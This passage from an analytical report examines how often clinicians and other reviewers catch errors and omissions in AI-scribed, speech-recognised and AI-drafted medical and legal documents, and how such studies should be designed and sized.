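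Both methods did very badly on notes where a fact was missing from its usual place but appeared elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the list method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Some clinicians would not call those notes defective, but a clinician who reads only the examination section could miss an important finding.

The false alarm rates also rose sharply on real scribe notes. Among 174 notes in which the census had found no error, the list method flagged 22.4% and the single prompt 44.2%. Some of those flags probably marked real omissions that the census had missed or rejected, so the actual false alarm rate is unknown. For now, these judges are better suited to choosing which notes a person should read than to counting the errors.

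### How many omissions people find

People also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues collected published figures on human reviewers but did not test any themselves. In one study, physicians checking drafted patient messages caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, close to their catch rate for false statements. In another, twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, with a mean of 61.8%. That task was easier because readers could tell from the remaining text that a word was missing.

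In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians looked for omissions in AI summaries with the source text beside them. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. All three found more when software highlighted source sentences that the summary might have left out. *CARE* presents these results as preliminary because the study involved only three clinicians and no real patients.

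A clinician signing notes usually has less help than that. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in a simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which isn't long enough to replay most consultations.

Raters in an audit will miss omissions for the same reasons, but comparing two raters' lists gives a rough estimate of how many they miss. Suppose one rater finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second rater found 8 of the first rater's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If that rater also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is 10 ÷ (2/3) = 15, one more than the 14 they found together. This assumes that an error one rater misses is no harder for the other to find. Some omissions are hard for everyone, so the true total is probably higher.

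### How many notes to check

Suppose a clinic checks 50 signed notes and finds no serious error. If the true share of notes with a serious error is p, and the notes are independent, the chance of 50 clean notes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 5.8%

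The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. If n notes contain no errors, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, which here is 3 ÷ 50 = 6%. At that rate, a clinic that signs 1,000 notes a month would sign about 60 with a serious error. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean notes, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. The shortcut works poorly for very small samples. For five clean notes it gives 60%, while the exact answer is 45%.

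The 6% limit holds only if the raters find every serious error. If they find only half, the limit roughly doubles to 12%. The limit also rises if the notes come from only a few people. With ten notes from each of five physicians and the intraclass correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, the design effect is 3.7. The 50 notes are equivalent to about 14 independent notes, and the limit is close to 20%.

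Measuring the catch rate for serious errors takes a much larger sample, because most drafts don't contain one. Davis physicians reported serious errors in 5.3% of drafts, so 100 drafts would contain about five. Even if the clinicians caught all five, their true catch rate could be as low as 55%, because at that rate they would still catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55<sup>5</sup>). Collecting 100 serious errors would take roughly 1,900 drafts.

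A clinic can reduce the work by checking a larger share of the notes that an automated judge flags and a smaller random sample of the rest. It then needs to give each flagged note less weight in the overall error rate, in proportion to the oversampling. Planting errors in test drafts takes even less work, but clinicians who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

### After the signature

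Other people and systems reuse signed notes. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter that presents no data and was not peer-reviewed, describes how errors in them could spread. If a note has the wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it. If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. Referrals, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may also draw on the note.

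Copying between notes was common before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital records in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated. Scribes may add another way for old errors to reach new notes. According to Palm and colleagues, Suki's scribe first retrieves patient information from the health record. An error in a note signed in March could therefore become source material for a draft in June.

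Copies also make errors harder to recognise. A wrong diagnosis that appears in four notes looks well supported, although all four may come from one bad draft. An auditor who checks notes against the patient's record could then mark a fifth copy as correct.

Sorin and Klang want studies to follow errors from the visit into later notes, orders and summaries, and to record whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. A hospital could start with the retained errors from its own audit and search each patient's later notes for the same wrong dose or diagnosis. A search won't find omissions, so someone would have to read the later notes and judge whether the missing fact would have changed what the next clinician did.

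## Speech recognition errors that survive sign-off

Doctors have been correcting machine-transcribed dictation for decades. Radiologists have used speech recognition since 1981, according to *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015). Dictation also provides the clearest measurement of what review removes, because researchers can resolve most disagreements about what the text should say by checking the recording.

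### From the recording to the signature

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two US health systems. Both systems used *back-end* dictation, in which software transcribes the physician's recording, a professional transcriptionist corrects the transcript, and the physician reviews and signs the result.

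For each note, a student replayed the recording at different speeds and transcribed what the physician had said. Two annotators compared the note at each stage with this transcript and marked every difference. Two physicians then decided which errors were *clinically significant*, meaning they could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing and litigation.

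| Stage | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw software output | 8,161 | 7.4 | 96.3% | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 58.1% | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 0.3 | 42.4% | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors. The physicians removed 29% of what remained, or about a quarter going by the rounded rates.

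Both percentages are net of any errors the reviewers introduced. The physicians caught 29% of the errors if they introduced none, but if they introduced 50, they caught 183 of the 461, or 40%. They could have introduced some when they added information to 59 notes, deleted it from 37 and changed the style of 71. If each error the transcriptionists left was one word, the physicians could have corrected them all by changing only one word in 240.

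The physicians removed 20 of the 41 clinically significant errors (49%), compared with 27% of the others. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Removing half would be a respectable result for such a dull task, because a physician had to read about 2,700 words, or five average notes, to come across one clinically significant error.

What kind of error it was made a large difference. The next table covers only the physicians' review.

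| Type of error | Before | After | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 31 | 12 | 61% |
| Wrong word from unclear speech | 99 | 58 | 41% |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |
| Added words | 99 | 81 | 18% |
| Wrong numbers | 12 | 10 | 17% |
| Other | 46 | 34 | 26% |

Physicians corrected most of the nonsense, which is easy to spot, but restored far fewer of the missing words. In one note, a physician dictated that oxycodone, an opioid, should be taken every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither reviewer put it back. Language models rarely write nonsense, so AI drafts probably contain fewer of the errors these physicians were best at removing.

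When a transcriptionist can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes (7.4%) still had these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A blank is much like an error planted to test reviewers, because anyone who reads the sentence can see that it is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues take the unfilled blanks as evidence that some clinicians review notes superficially or not at all.

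Physicians may also have forgotten some of what they had dictated by the time they signed. Transcriptionists typically returned a note within about an hour, but physicians then took a median of 23 hours to sign it. The longest delay was 146 days. Other staff could already read the unsigned notes, so an error could do harm before the physician reviewed the note.

Of the errors left after transcription, physicians removed 59% in office notes but only 16% in discharge summaries and 19% in operative notes. (The paper gives two counts of these errors for office notes, 239 and 128, and only 128 fits its total.) All the office notes came from one of the two health systems, so local habits may explain the gap. The systems did differ, and the quality of the draft was evidently a poor guide to the quality of the signed note. The system with slightly more errors in its raw output (7.6 per 100 words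 against 6.6) had fewer in its signed notes (0.2 against 0.6).

These counts have weaknesses. The students consulted the transcriptionist's version while writing out the recording, so they may have carried over some of its mistakes, which would make the transcriptionists' error rate look too low. The annotators also missed errors. In a subset of 33 notes, they found 329 errors between them, but only 171 were marked by both annotators. Most of the errors that only one of them marked were minor changes to everyday words. The reference standard is the dictation, so if a physician dictated the wrong dose and the software transcribed it faithfully, the dose counts as correct.

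### Without a transcriptionist

In *front-end* dictation, the physician speaks directly into the patient's record and corrects the text alone. Zhou writes in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the final report on the grant, that both health systems made this their main form of dictation during the research. Most notes therefore no longer went through the stage that had removed 94% of the errors.

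Physicians correct far more than 29% of errors when the page is full of obvious mistakes, so applying that rate to the raw output would overestimate the errors left in an average signed note of 507 words, at about 27. In a simulation from the same project, ten physicians dictated notes about fictional patients while researchers filmed the screen. The software made 63 errors, and the physicians, who knew they were being recorded, corrected 37 (59%).

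The physicians in the simulation corrected every error in a medical term. The 26 errors they missed were all in ordinary language, such as pronouns, articles, punctuation and negation. In interviews, they most often cited people's names and medications as the software's weak points, but the most common errors in the videos were in short words. A missing "no" can reverse a diagnosis. A spellchecker is little help with these errors because the speech recognition software can only produce words in its dictionary. For example, it wrote "There is no facial Miami" when the physician had said "hypomimia", a loss of facial expression.

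Goss, Zhou and Weiner (2016), in *Incidence of speech recognition errors in the emergency department*, examined a random sample of 100 notes that emergency physicians had dictated in early 2012. The notes contained 128 errors, or 1.3 per note, and 71 notes had at least one. Two emergency physicians reviewed the notes and judged 19 of the errors critical. These critical errors appeared in 15 notes. KevinMD (2016), a medical blog, quotes one garbled sentence: "patient up been admitted for stable gait."

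Serious errors therefore appeared in 15% of the notes in the emergency study, about twice the 7.8% in the signed back-end notes. A higher rate is expected without a transcriptionist, but the two studies also differ in year, type of note and definition of a serious error. The checkers in the emergency study seem to have worked from the notes alone, since KevinMD lists only "possible interpretations" of the critical errors. If so, they would have missed any deleted word that left a sensible sentence. Deletions made up 18% of the errors they found, compared with 41% in the signed notes that Zhou's team checked against audio. The true number of errors per note was probably higher than 1.3.

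Clinicians seem to underestimate how often speech recognition makes errors. "Most clinicians perceive the error rates to be lower," Goss says in Relias Media's *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks*. In Zhou's survey of clinicians who used front-end dictation, 44% reported five or fewer errors per document, though they could count only the errors they noticed.

### Harm, audits and disclaimers

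Relias Media describes a 25-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with an infected arm. Her doctor dictated that she had missed her "period", and the software typed a full stop instead of the word. She returned the next day with a worse infection, and a doctor prescribed an antibiotic that is unsafe in pregnancy.

The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits US hospitals, describes a worse case, in which a dictated discharge summary gave a diabetic patient's insulin dose as 80 units instead of 8. A nurse passed on information from the summary, rather than the medication list, to a rehabilitation hospital, and the patient received the wrong dose and died. A jury awarded her family $140 million in punitive damages in 2012. The hospital had sent the summary abroad for editing, so human editing before the text enters the chart does not guarantee that errors are caught. The commission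 still prefers an outside editor to having the clinician correct the text alone.

Malpractice claims very rarely involve dictation software. Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*, found nine cases of harm among about 51,000 closed claims, or one in 5,700. Zhou, who worked on the analysis, told Relias Media that the software had contributed to the harm in these cases but had not directly caused it. The count can't be turned into a rate of harm, because most patients whose notes contain a wrong word will never find out, and a case is counted only if the patient was injured, someone brought a claim, and the file linked the injury to dictation.

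The Joint Commission suggests having a documentation specialist check a random 1% of dictated documents. For a clinic that signs 1,000 notes a month, that is ten notes. If 7.8% of the clinic's notes had a clinically significant error, as in the 2016 sample, the specialist would find no such errors in 44% of months, even if they never missed one. A full year of checks that found no such errors, covering 120 notes, would only rule out rates above about 2.5%. The suggestion is a sensible minimum, but a clinic should pool several months of checks before drawing conclusions.

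Some doctors add a disclaimer instead. The traditional wording, "dictated but not read", tells the next reader that nobody has checked the text. More recent versions attribute errors to the software. One reported to the Joint Commission warns of wrong or sound-alike words and tells readers to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred". Another, reproduced in the Journal of AHIMA, a health records publication, asks readers to "excuse any errors that have escaped final proofreading".

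Disclaimers leave proofreading to readers who have neither the recording nor any memory of the dictation. A reader may be able to tell from context that "grown mass" should be "groin mass", an error that remained in one of the signed notes from 2016. But context won't reveal that "as needed" is missing from a prescription, and missing words were the largest group of errors left after signing. If the same disclaimer appears automatically on every note, readers also can't use it to tell which notes the doctor read.

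A disclaimer does not seem to protect the doctor either. A law firm cited by the Journal of AHIMA thought a disclaimer would probably increase the risk of liability. A Medicare contractor said physicians remain responsible for everything in the report, whether or not it includes a disclaimer.

### Radiology reports

Radiologists took up dictation software early, so researchers could compare its reports with those of human transcriptionists. AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* describes the best-known comparison, which covered 615 breast imaging reports on complex cases in Canada. Major errors, meaning those that affected the understanding of the report and so the patient's care, appeared in 23% of the reports dictated to software and 4% of those transcribed conventionally. Neither seniority nor being a native speaker of English made much difference.

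According to Medical Xpress' *Error rate higher in breast imaging reports generated by automatic speech recognition* (2011), a team transcribed and reviewed the conventional reports. The comparison is therefore between two entire workflows, one of which has an extra reader, so it is weaker evidence about the software itself.

The trade site AuntMinnie reported an older comparison that found errors in 4.8% of software-transcribed reports and 2.1% of conventional ones. None of the errors would have changed a patient's treatment, although some sentences, such as "the liver is empty-handed dense", had no clear meaning. In both studies, human transcription left fewer errors, but the rates differ too much for either study to provide a safe estimate for another hospital.

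In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve radiologists in China 100 reports with 64 planted errors. Twelve of these errors were omissions, such as a missing "no" before "fracture", or a finding that the report's conclusion left out. The 61.8% average for missing words in the previous section comes from these omissions. Results differed greatly by experience level, and are shown here with the four radiologists at each level combined.

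| Level | Omissions caught (of 48) | All errors caught (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 36 (75%) | 207 (81%) |
| Attending radiologists | 32 (67%) | 175 (68%) |
| Residents (in training) | 21 (44%) | 116 (45%) |

(The abstract says that one resident caught 25% of the omissions, but the detailed results give 42%.)

Omissions were only slightly harder to catch than other errors, probably because many left a contradiction in the report, such as fluid in the sinuses under "findings" and "normal study" under "impression". The radiologists caught more errors in X-ray reports (about 71%) than in CT and MRI reports (about 59%). They had only the text, so the test doesn't show how well they would check a report against the image. That check matters more when software drafts the report from the image.

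*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a similar test in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of planted errors, while attendings and residents caught 80.0%. Catch rates evidently depend a good deal on the reports and on which errors researchers plant.

The radiologists in the Chinese study knew they were looking for errors. The fastest spent 109 seconds on each report and the slowest 193, so 100 reports took them between three and five and a half hours. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review over 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026). At the test's pace, proofreading alone would fill much of their working day, so in practice they presumably read faster and miss more errors.

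### Newer recognisers and automated proofreading

The 7.4% error rate comes from 2016 software and is out of date, as are the earlier figures. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* cites a 2001 test in which an IBM radiology product had an error rate of 10.3%. Vendors once claimed accuracy of up to 99%, which would still leave about five errors in a 507-word note.

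*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review from April 2026, suggests that current software still omits some of what people say. In psychiatric settings, it missed about one in five terms related to depression and did worse on statements about self-harm. Other studies in the review found that it handled names, numbers and medications well but often dropped short replies such as "don't know". A physician who checks the drug names and skims the rest would miss these omissions.

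Software can also proofread. In 2025, radiologists still did not routinely have tools that checked more than spelling and grammar, according to *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*. Results published since then are promising but uneven. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-R1 caught three of the 12 planted omissions with instructions alone, and all 12 when its prompt also contained six sample reports. It flagged 207 of 800 real reports, and 117 of those had a genuine error.

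False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) tested three versions of a checker on 1,000 reports. The simplest flagged 192 reports, and 6.3% of its flags were correct. The best flagged 88, of which 15.9% were correct. Each version found between 12 and 14 errors, so a radiologist using the best one would read about six flagged reports for every real error. That is still much less work than rereading all 1,000, but the radiologist has to stay attentive through the false alarms to catch the real errors.

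*RadCLARE*, published in December 2025, reports on a checker in clinical use in China. The error rate in finalised reports fell from 4.19% to 0.85% after the hospital introduced the checker. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as radiologists taking more care once they know software is checking their work.

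## Writing from scratch compared with editing a flawed draft

To find out whether AI drafts make documents worse, researchers have to compare edited drafts with what similar people write from scratch. An error that remains after editing might have occurred without the draft. For example, a doctor who signs a drafted note with a missing penicillin allergy might also have forgotten the allergy when writing the note alone. Palm and colleagues found hallucinations in notes that physicians wrote themselves, too.

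### The three-arm design

The most informative experiment has three conditions. Participants write some documents from scratch, produce others by editing a correct draft, and produce the rest by editing a draft with a planted error. Every case appears in all three conditions, so a checker can look for the same error in each set of documents.

| Arms compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
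| Flawed draft and from scratch | The harm from a draft that contains the error |
| Correct draft and from scratch | The protection from a draft that gets the point right |
| Flawed draft and correct draft | How far reviewers follow whatever the draft contains |

A study without a from-scratch arm can only compare editing flawed drafts with editing correct ones. Suppose a wrong dose appears in 40% of the documents edited from flawed drafts and in 2% of those edited from correct drafts. If people writing from scratch get the dose wrong 5% of the time, the flawed draft makes the error much more likely. If they get it wrong 60% of the time, even the flawed draft makes the error less likely, perhaps because seeing any dose prompts people to look it up. Without the from-scratch arm, the study would report the same 40% and 2% in either case.

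Researchers can also skip the planted errors and compare writing from scratch with editing whatever the software produces. This measures the current software's overall effect, which is often what a buyer wants to know. But it mixes good drafts with bad ones, so it's a poor basis for predicting the effect when the software changes or clinicians use it on harder cases.

### How often drafts must be wrong to do harm

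In a hypothetical experiment, a given error appears in 5% of documents written from scratch, 2% of those edited from a correct draft and 40% of those edited from a flawed draft. Editing a flawed draft raises the error rate by 35 percentage points, to eight times the rate for writing from scratch.

Whether the software does harm overall depends on how many of its drafts contain the error. Let f be the share of flawed drafts, d the error rate after editing a flawed draft, and c the error rate after editing a correct one:

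overall error rate = f × d + (1 − f) × c

| Share of drafts with the error | Error rate in signed documents | Change from writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | −2.6 points |
| 5% | 3.9% | −1.1 points |
| 10% | 5.8% | +0.8 points |
| 20% | 9.6% | +4.6 points |
| 50% | 21.0% | +16.0 points |

If s is the error rate from scratch, the software breaks even when the share of flawed drafts is:

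(s − c) ÷ (d − c) = (5 − 2) ÷ (40 − 2) ≈ 7.9%

The break-even share of flawed drafts is higher when reviewers catch more errors. If the error survived in only 20% of documents edited from flawed drafts, that share would rise to about 17%. If correct drafts gave no protection against the error, the break-even share would fall to zero, and every flawed draft would be a net loss.

The calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same no matter how often the drafts are wrong. They probably don't, since someone who keeps finding errors is likely to read more carefully than someone who hasn't found one for a month.

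In this example, the harm is also much easier to detect than the benefit. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level), distinguishing 40% from 5% takes roughly 25 independent documents per arm, while distinguishing 2% from 5% takes about 600. A small experiment can easily detect the errors that flawed drafts cause but miss the reduction in errors from correct drafts, which makes the software look worse than it is.

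### Making the comparison fair

If clinicians choose when to use a draft, they may let the software handle routine cases and write the delicate ones themselves. Random assignment prevents this. *Counterbalancing* also rotates the cases, so that a hard case counts equally against every arm:

| | Cases 1–8 | Cases 9–16 | Cases 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | From scratch | Correct draft | Flawed draft |
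| Group B | Correct draft | Flawed draft | From scratch |
| Group C | Flawed draft | From scratch | Correct draft |

In this scheme, no participant sees a case twice. When participants have to write up each case both from scratch and by editing a draft, a gap between the two attempts helps them forget the first. In *Astra* (2026), a test of software that drafts CT reports, radiologists waited two weeks before reporting the same scans under the other condition.

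Scorers shouldn't know which arm each document came from. This is difficult when AI drafts have a recognisable style, but less difficult with planted errors, because the scorer only has to check whether a particular error is there.

Planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes and occur about as often. Reviewers who find an error in every second draft will become suspicious, which reviewers at work may not. The time limit should also be realistic, because people with unlimited time can check every line, while too little time prevents those writing from scratch from finishing and makes editing a draft look better than it is.

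Senior radiologists in teaching hospitals normally start from a resident's draft instead of writing from scratch, so the useful comparison for them is between an AI draft and a resident's. In *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024), senior radiologists edited drafts by the AI or by residents, while residents either wrote reports from scratch or edited AI drafts.

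### Prescribing with correct and incorrect alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, used all three arms, but with alerts instead of drafts. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of requested medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing system gave no alerts in three scenarios, flagged the dangerous medicine in another three, and flagged a safe medicine instead in the other three. The students could look up any drug in a reference, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

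| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Prescribing errors of all kinds | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Students did worse with incorrect alerts than with no alerts. By the break-even formula, alerts would still reduce the number of missed dangers unless more than 59% of scenarios had incorrect ones. The threshold is this high because students working alone missed half the dangers. Correct alerts did not significantly change how often students withheld safe medicines, so there was no benefit there to offset the false alarms.

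The paper's abstract gives percentage-point differences as plain percentages, which are easy to misread. For simple scenarios, its "38.3% reduction" in missed errors is a fall from 45.8% to 7.5%, a relative reduction of 84% with alerts. Neither interruptions nor longer scenarios significantly affected how much the students relied on incorrect alerts.

A 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a similar pattern among 223 health professionals making simulated diagnoses. Correct AI advice multiplied the probability (presumably the odds) of an accurate decision by ten, and incorrect advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI advice.

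*Augmentation or erosion*, also a 2026 review, describes another experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the experiment had no unaided arm, the results don't show how much of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers came from bad advice lowering accuracy and how much from good advice raising it.

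### Chest CT reports

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a three-arm experiment with drafted documents. One qualified radiologist and two residents each reported on 20 chest CT scans, half from an AI draft and half from a standard template. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and insert one to three errors into half of them.

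The median reporting time fell 24% with the drafts, from 573 to 435 seconds, but the gain varied widely between readers. One reader's mean time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015, although that reader's median fell slightly.

An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with the drafts (about eight errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with the template (about 11 in 29). The difference was not statistically significant. With counts this small, the drafts could have done anything from cutting the error rate by about 70% to raising it by about 75%, so the paper's claim that accuracy was maintained is stronger than its data support. Reports from drafts with planted errors also didn't differ significantly from template reports, but only about 15 reports came from such drafts.

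The template also complicates the comparison because it was itself a draft. It described a normal chest, with phrases such as "No pleural effusion" already in place, so it was wrong about every abnormality the patient had. The comparison is the right one for a department that already uses templates, but it can't show how either method compares with starting from a blank page.

The reporting screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI drafts, whether true or false. This would have drawn attention to invented findings but not to missing ones. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI.

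### Discharge documents and patients' questions

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians completed it (four others withdrew before starting). Each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six fictional patients. Eight physicians edited drafts from the department's software, and nine wrote from scratch, using templates with the same structure. The researchers also had the unedited drafts scored. The table shows the average quality ratings out of ten.

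| | From scratch | Draft edited by a physician | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Referral letters | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The unedited drafts were worse than what the physicians wrote alone, but the edited versions were better than both. This counts against one simple worry, that editing a poor draft produces an equally poor document. The researchers suggest that the software found and organised the information, which left physicians free to judge it. In the main analysis, only the improvement in referral letters was statistically significant. The researchers also did not plant errors in the drafts, and a document with one wrong dose can still score eight out of ten.

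Editing took about 59 seconds less than writing from scratch for summaries and 53 seconds more for referrals, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.08). When the researchers treated every document as independent, ignoring that each physician had written several, both differences became significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.002).

Only one expert scored each case, so the trial didn't measure whether experts agreed with each other. The experts weren't supposed to know who or what had written each document, but they correctly identified 76% of the summaries written from scratch and 60% of the edited ones. The department had also helped develop the software.

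*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in both quality and speed. Nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts of others, and told the model what to change in the rest. The researchers rotated the questions so that each was answered once by every method. Other doctors from the group rated the answers without knowing which method had been used.

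| | From scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Ratings of "harmful" | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |

Both methods that used a draft produced significantly more accurate, complete and safe answers than writing from scratch. The raters could probably guess which answers doctors had written from scratch, because those were about a quarter as long as the others. Some of the gain in completeness must come from length alone.

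The time saved came from drafts that doctors left unchanged. The 34 answers they edited took about 50 seconds each, roughly as long as writing one from scratch. The other 110 must have averaged about 21 seconds, long enough to read a draft of some 60 words once. Even with 76% of drafts unedited, the answers were better than those the doctors wrote themselves.

Some of those unedited answers contained advice the doctor wouldn't have given. One draft said a patient could wash their hair after a week. The doctor would have said two weeks, but left the advice unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Whether this counts as a retained error depends on the reference standard.

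Instructing the model created a new source of errors. In five cases, the model didn't do what the doctor had asked. For example, it deleted the second sentence instead of the third.

An earlier study found larger changes in what doctors told patients. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, asked six cancer specialists to answer messages by hand and then to edit GPT-4's drafts. The handwritten replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies resembled the drafts in content, not the handwritten replies. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell patients to come in. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the physicians judged that the draft could cause severe harm if left unedited, and in one that it could cause death.

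Everyone in that study wrote by hand first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference. The researchers planted no errors, and the comparison doesn't give a catch rate for the harmful drafts.

### Law students with AI tools

The legal trials randomly assigned students access to a tool rather than a particular draft, so one student might have edited a complete draft while another only asked the tool a few questions.

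*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which compared work done without AI to work done with either o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, or Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Productivity rose significantly in five of six tasks, by 50% to 130%.

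LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve work quality and efficiency* (2025) gives more detail from the working paper on the trial, which had 127 students. In four of the six tasks, o1-preview improved quality by about 10% to 28%, and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. Neither helped with drafting a non-disclosure agreement. The gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Assignments completed with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations in total, compared with three for Vincent AI. If each tool accounted for a third of the assignments, that is about one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. According to the published paper, Vincent AI didn't add hallucinations, a conclusion that depends on comparison with the no-AI arm.

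How much AI helps may also depend on the student's skill. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law exams with and without GPT-4. The weakest students did better with GPT-4 than without it, and the strongest did worse.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial in which AI revised memos that about 100 students had written, instead of students revising AI drafts. Weak memos often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. However, every student used AI at this stage. Unusually good and unusually bad first attempts tend to be followed by more average ones, so a group revising without AI might have shown part of the same pattern. In an earlier stage that had a control group, students who used AI to synthesise legal sources did 50% to 70% better than those who didn't, and they kept an advantage in the next task, when nobody had AI.

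### Typing compared with dictation

Dictation offers an older comparison between typing a document and correcting a machine's version. In *Efficiency and safety of speech recognition for documentation*, Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2017) randomly assigned 35 emergency clinicians documentation tasks to complete with either a keyboard and mouse or speech recognition. ECRI's *Has Speech Recognition Software Advanced Enough for Safe Use with the EHR* (2017) reports that speech recognition was 18.1% slower and that the software needed significant development to be safe and effective for this work. The Hodgson group replicated its results in 2018.

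*Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* describes an observational study of two emergency departments, one where physicians typed their notes and one where they dictated them. Physicians spent about as long on their notes in both, but those who typed had significantly more interruptions. The departments could have differed in many other ways.

None of the experiments with drafted text had all three arms:

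| Experiment | No draft or advice | Known to be correct | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues (alerts) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues (suggested ratings) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acosta and colleagues | Template of normal findings | Yes | Yes |
| Takayama and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
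| Schwarcz and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Hodgson and colleagues | Yes (typing) | No | No |

### Automation bias and anchoring

Researchers usually offer automation bias and *anchoring* as the two explanations for why people keep a machine's errors. Anchoring means that a starting point pulls the final answer towards it, whoever supplied it. A reviewer with automation bias keeps "twice daily" because the software wrote it, while an anchored reviewer keeps it because it was already there and didn't seem wrong enough to change.

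Researchers can separate automation bias from anchoring because the two depend on different conditions. If a reviewer believes that a colleague wrote the draft, automation bias should weaken but anchoring should not. If a machine gives advice without any text, automation bias is still possible, but there is no wording to anchor on.

Lyell and colleagues provide some evidence of the second kind. When the system failed to flag a dangerous medicine, the students had no wrong text in front of them, yet they missed the danger 78% of the time instead of 49%. Automation bias explains this more easily than anchoring on wording does. However, the same scenarios included a false alarm about a safe medicine, so some students may have stopped looking once they thought they had found the problem.

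Automation bias can occur even when people look at the relevant information. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants followed bad advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. A log showing that a clinician opened the laboratory results before signing is therefore weak evidence that they checked the draft against those results.

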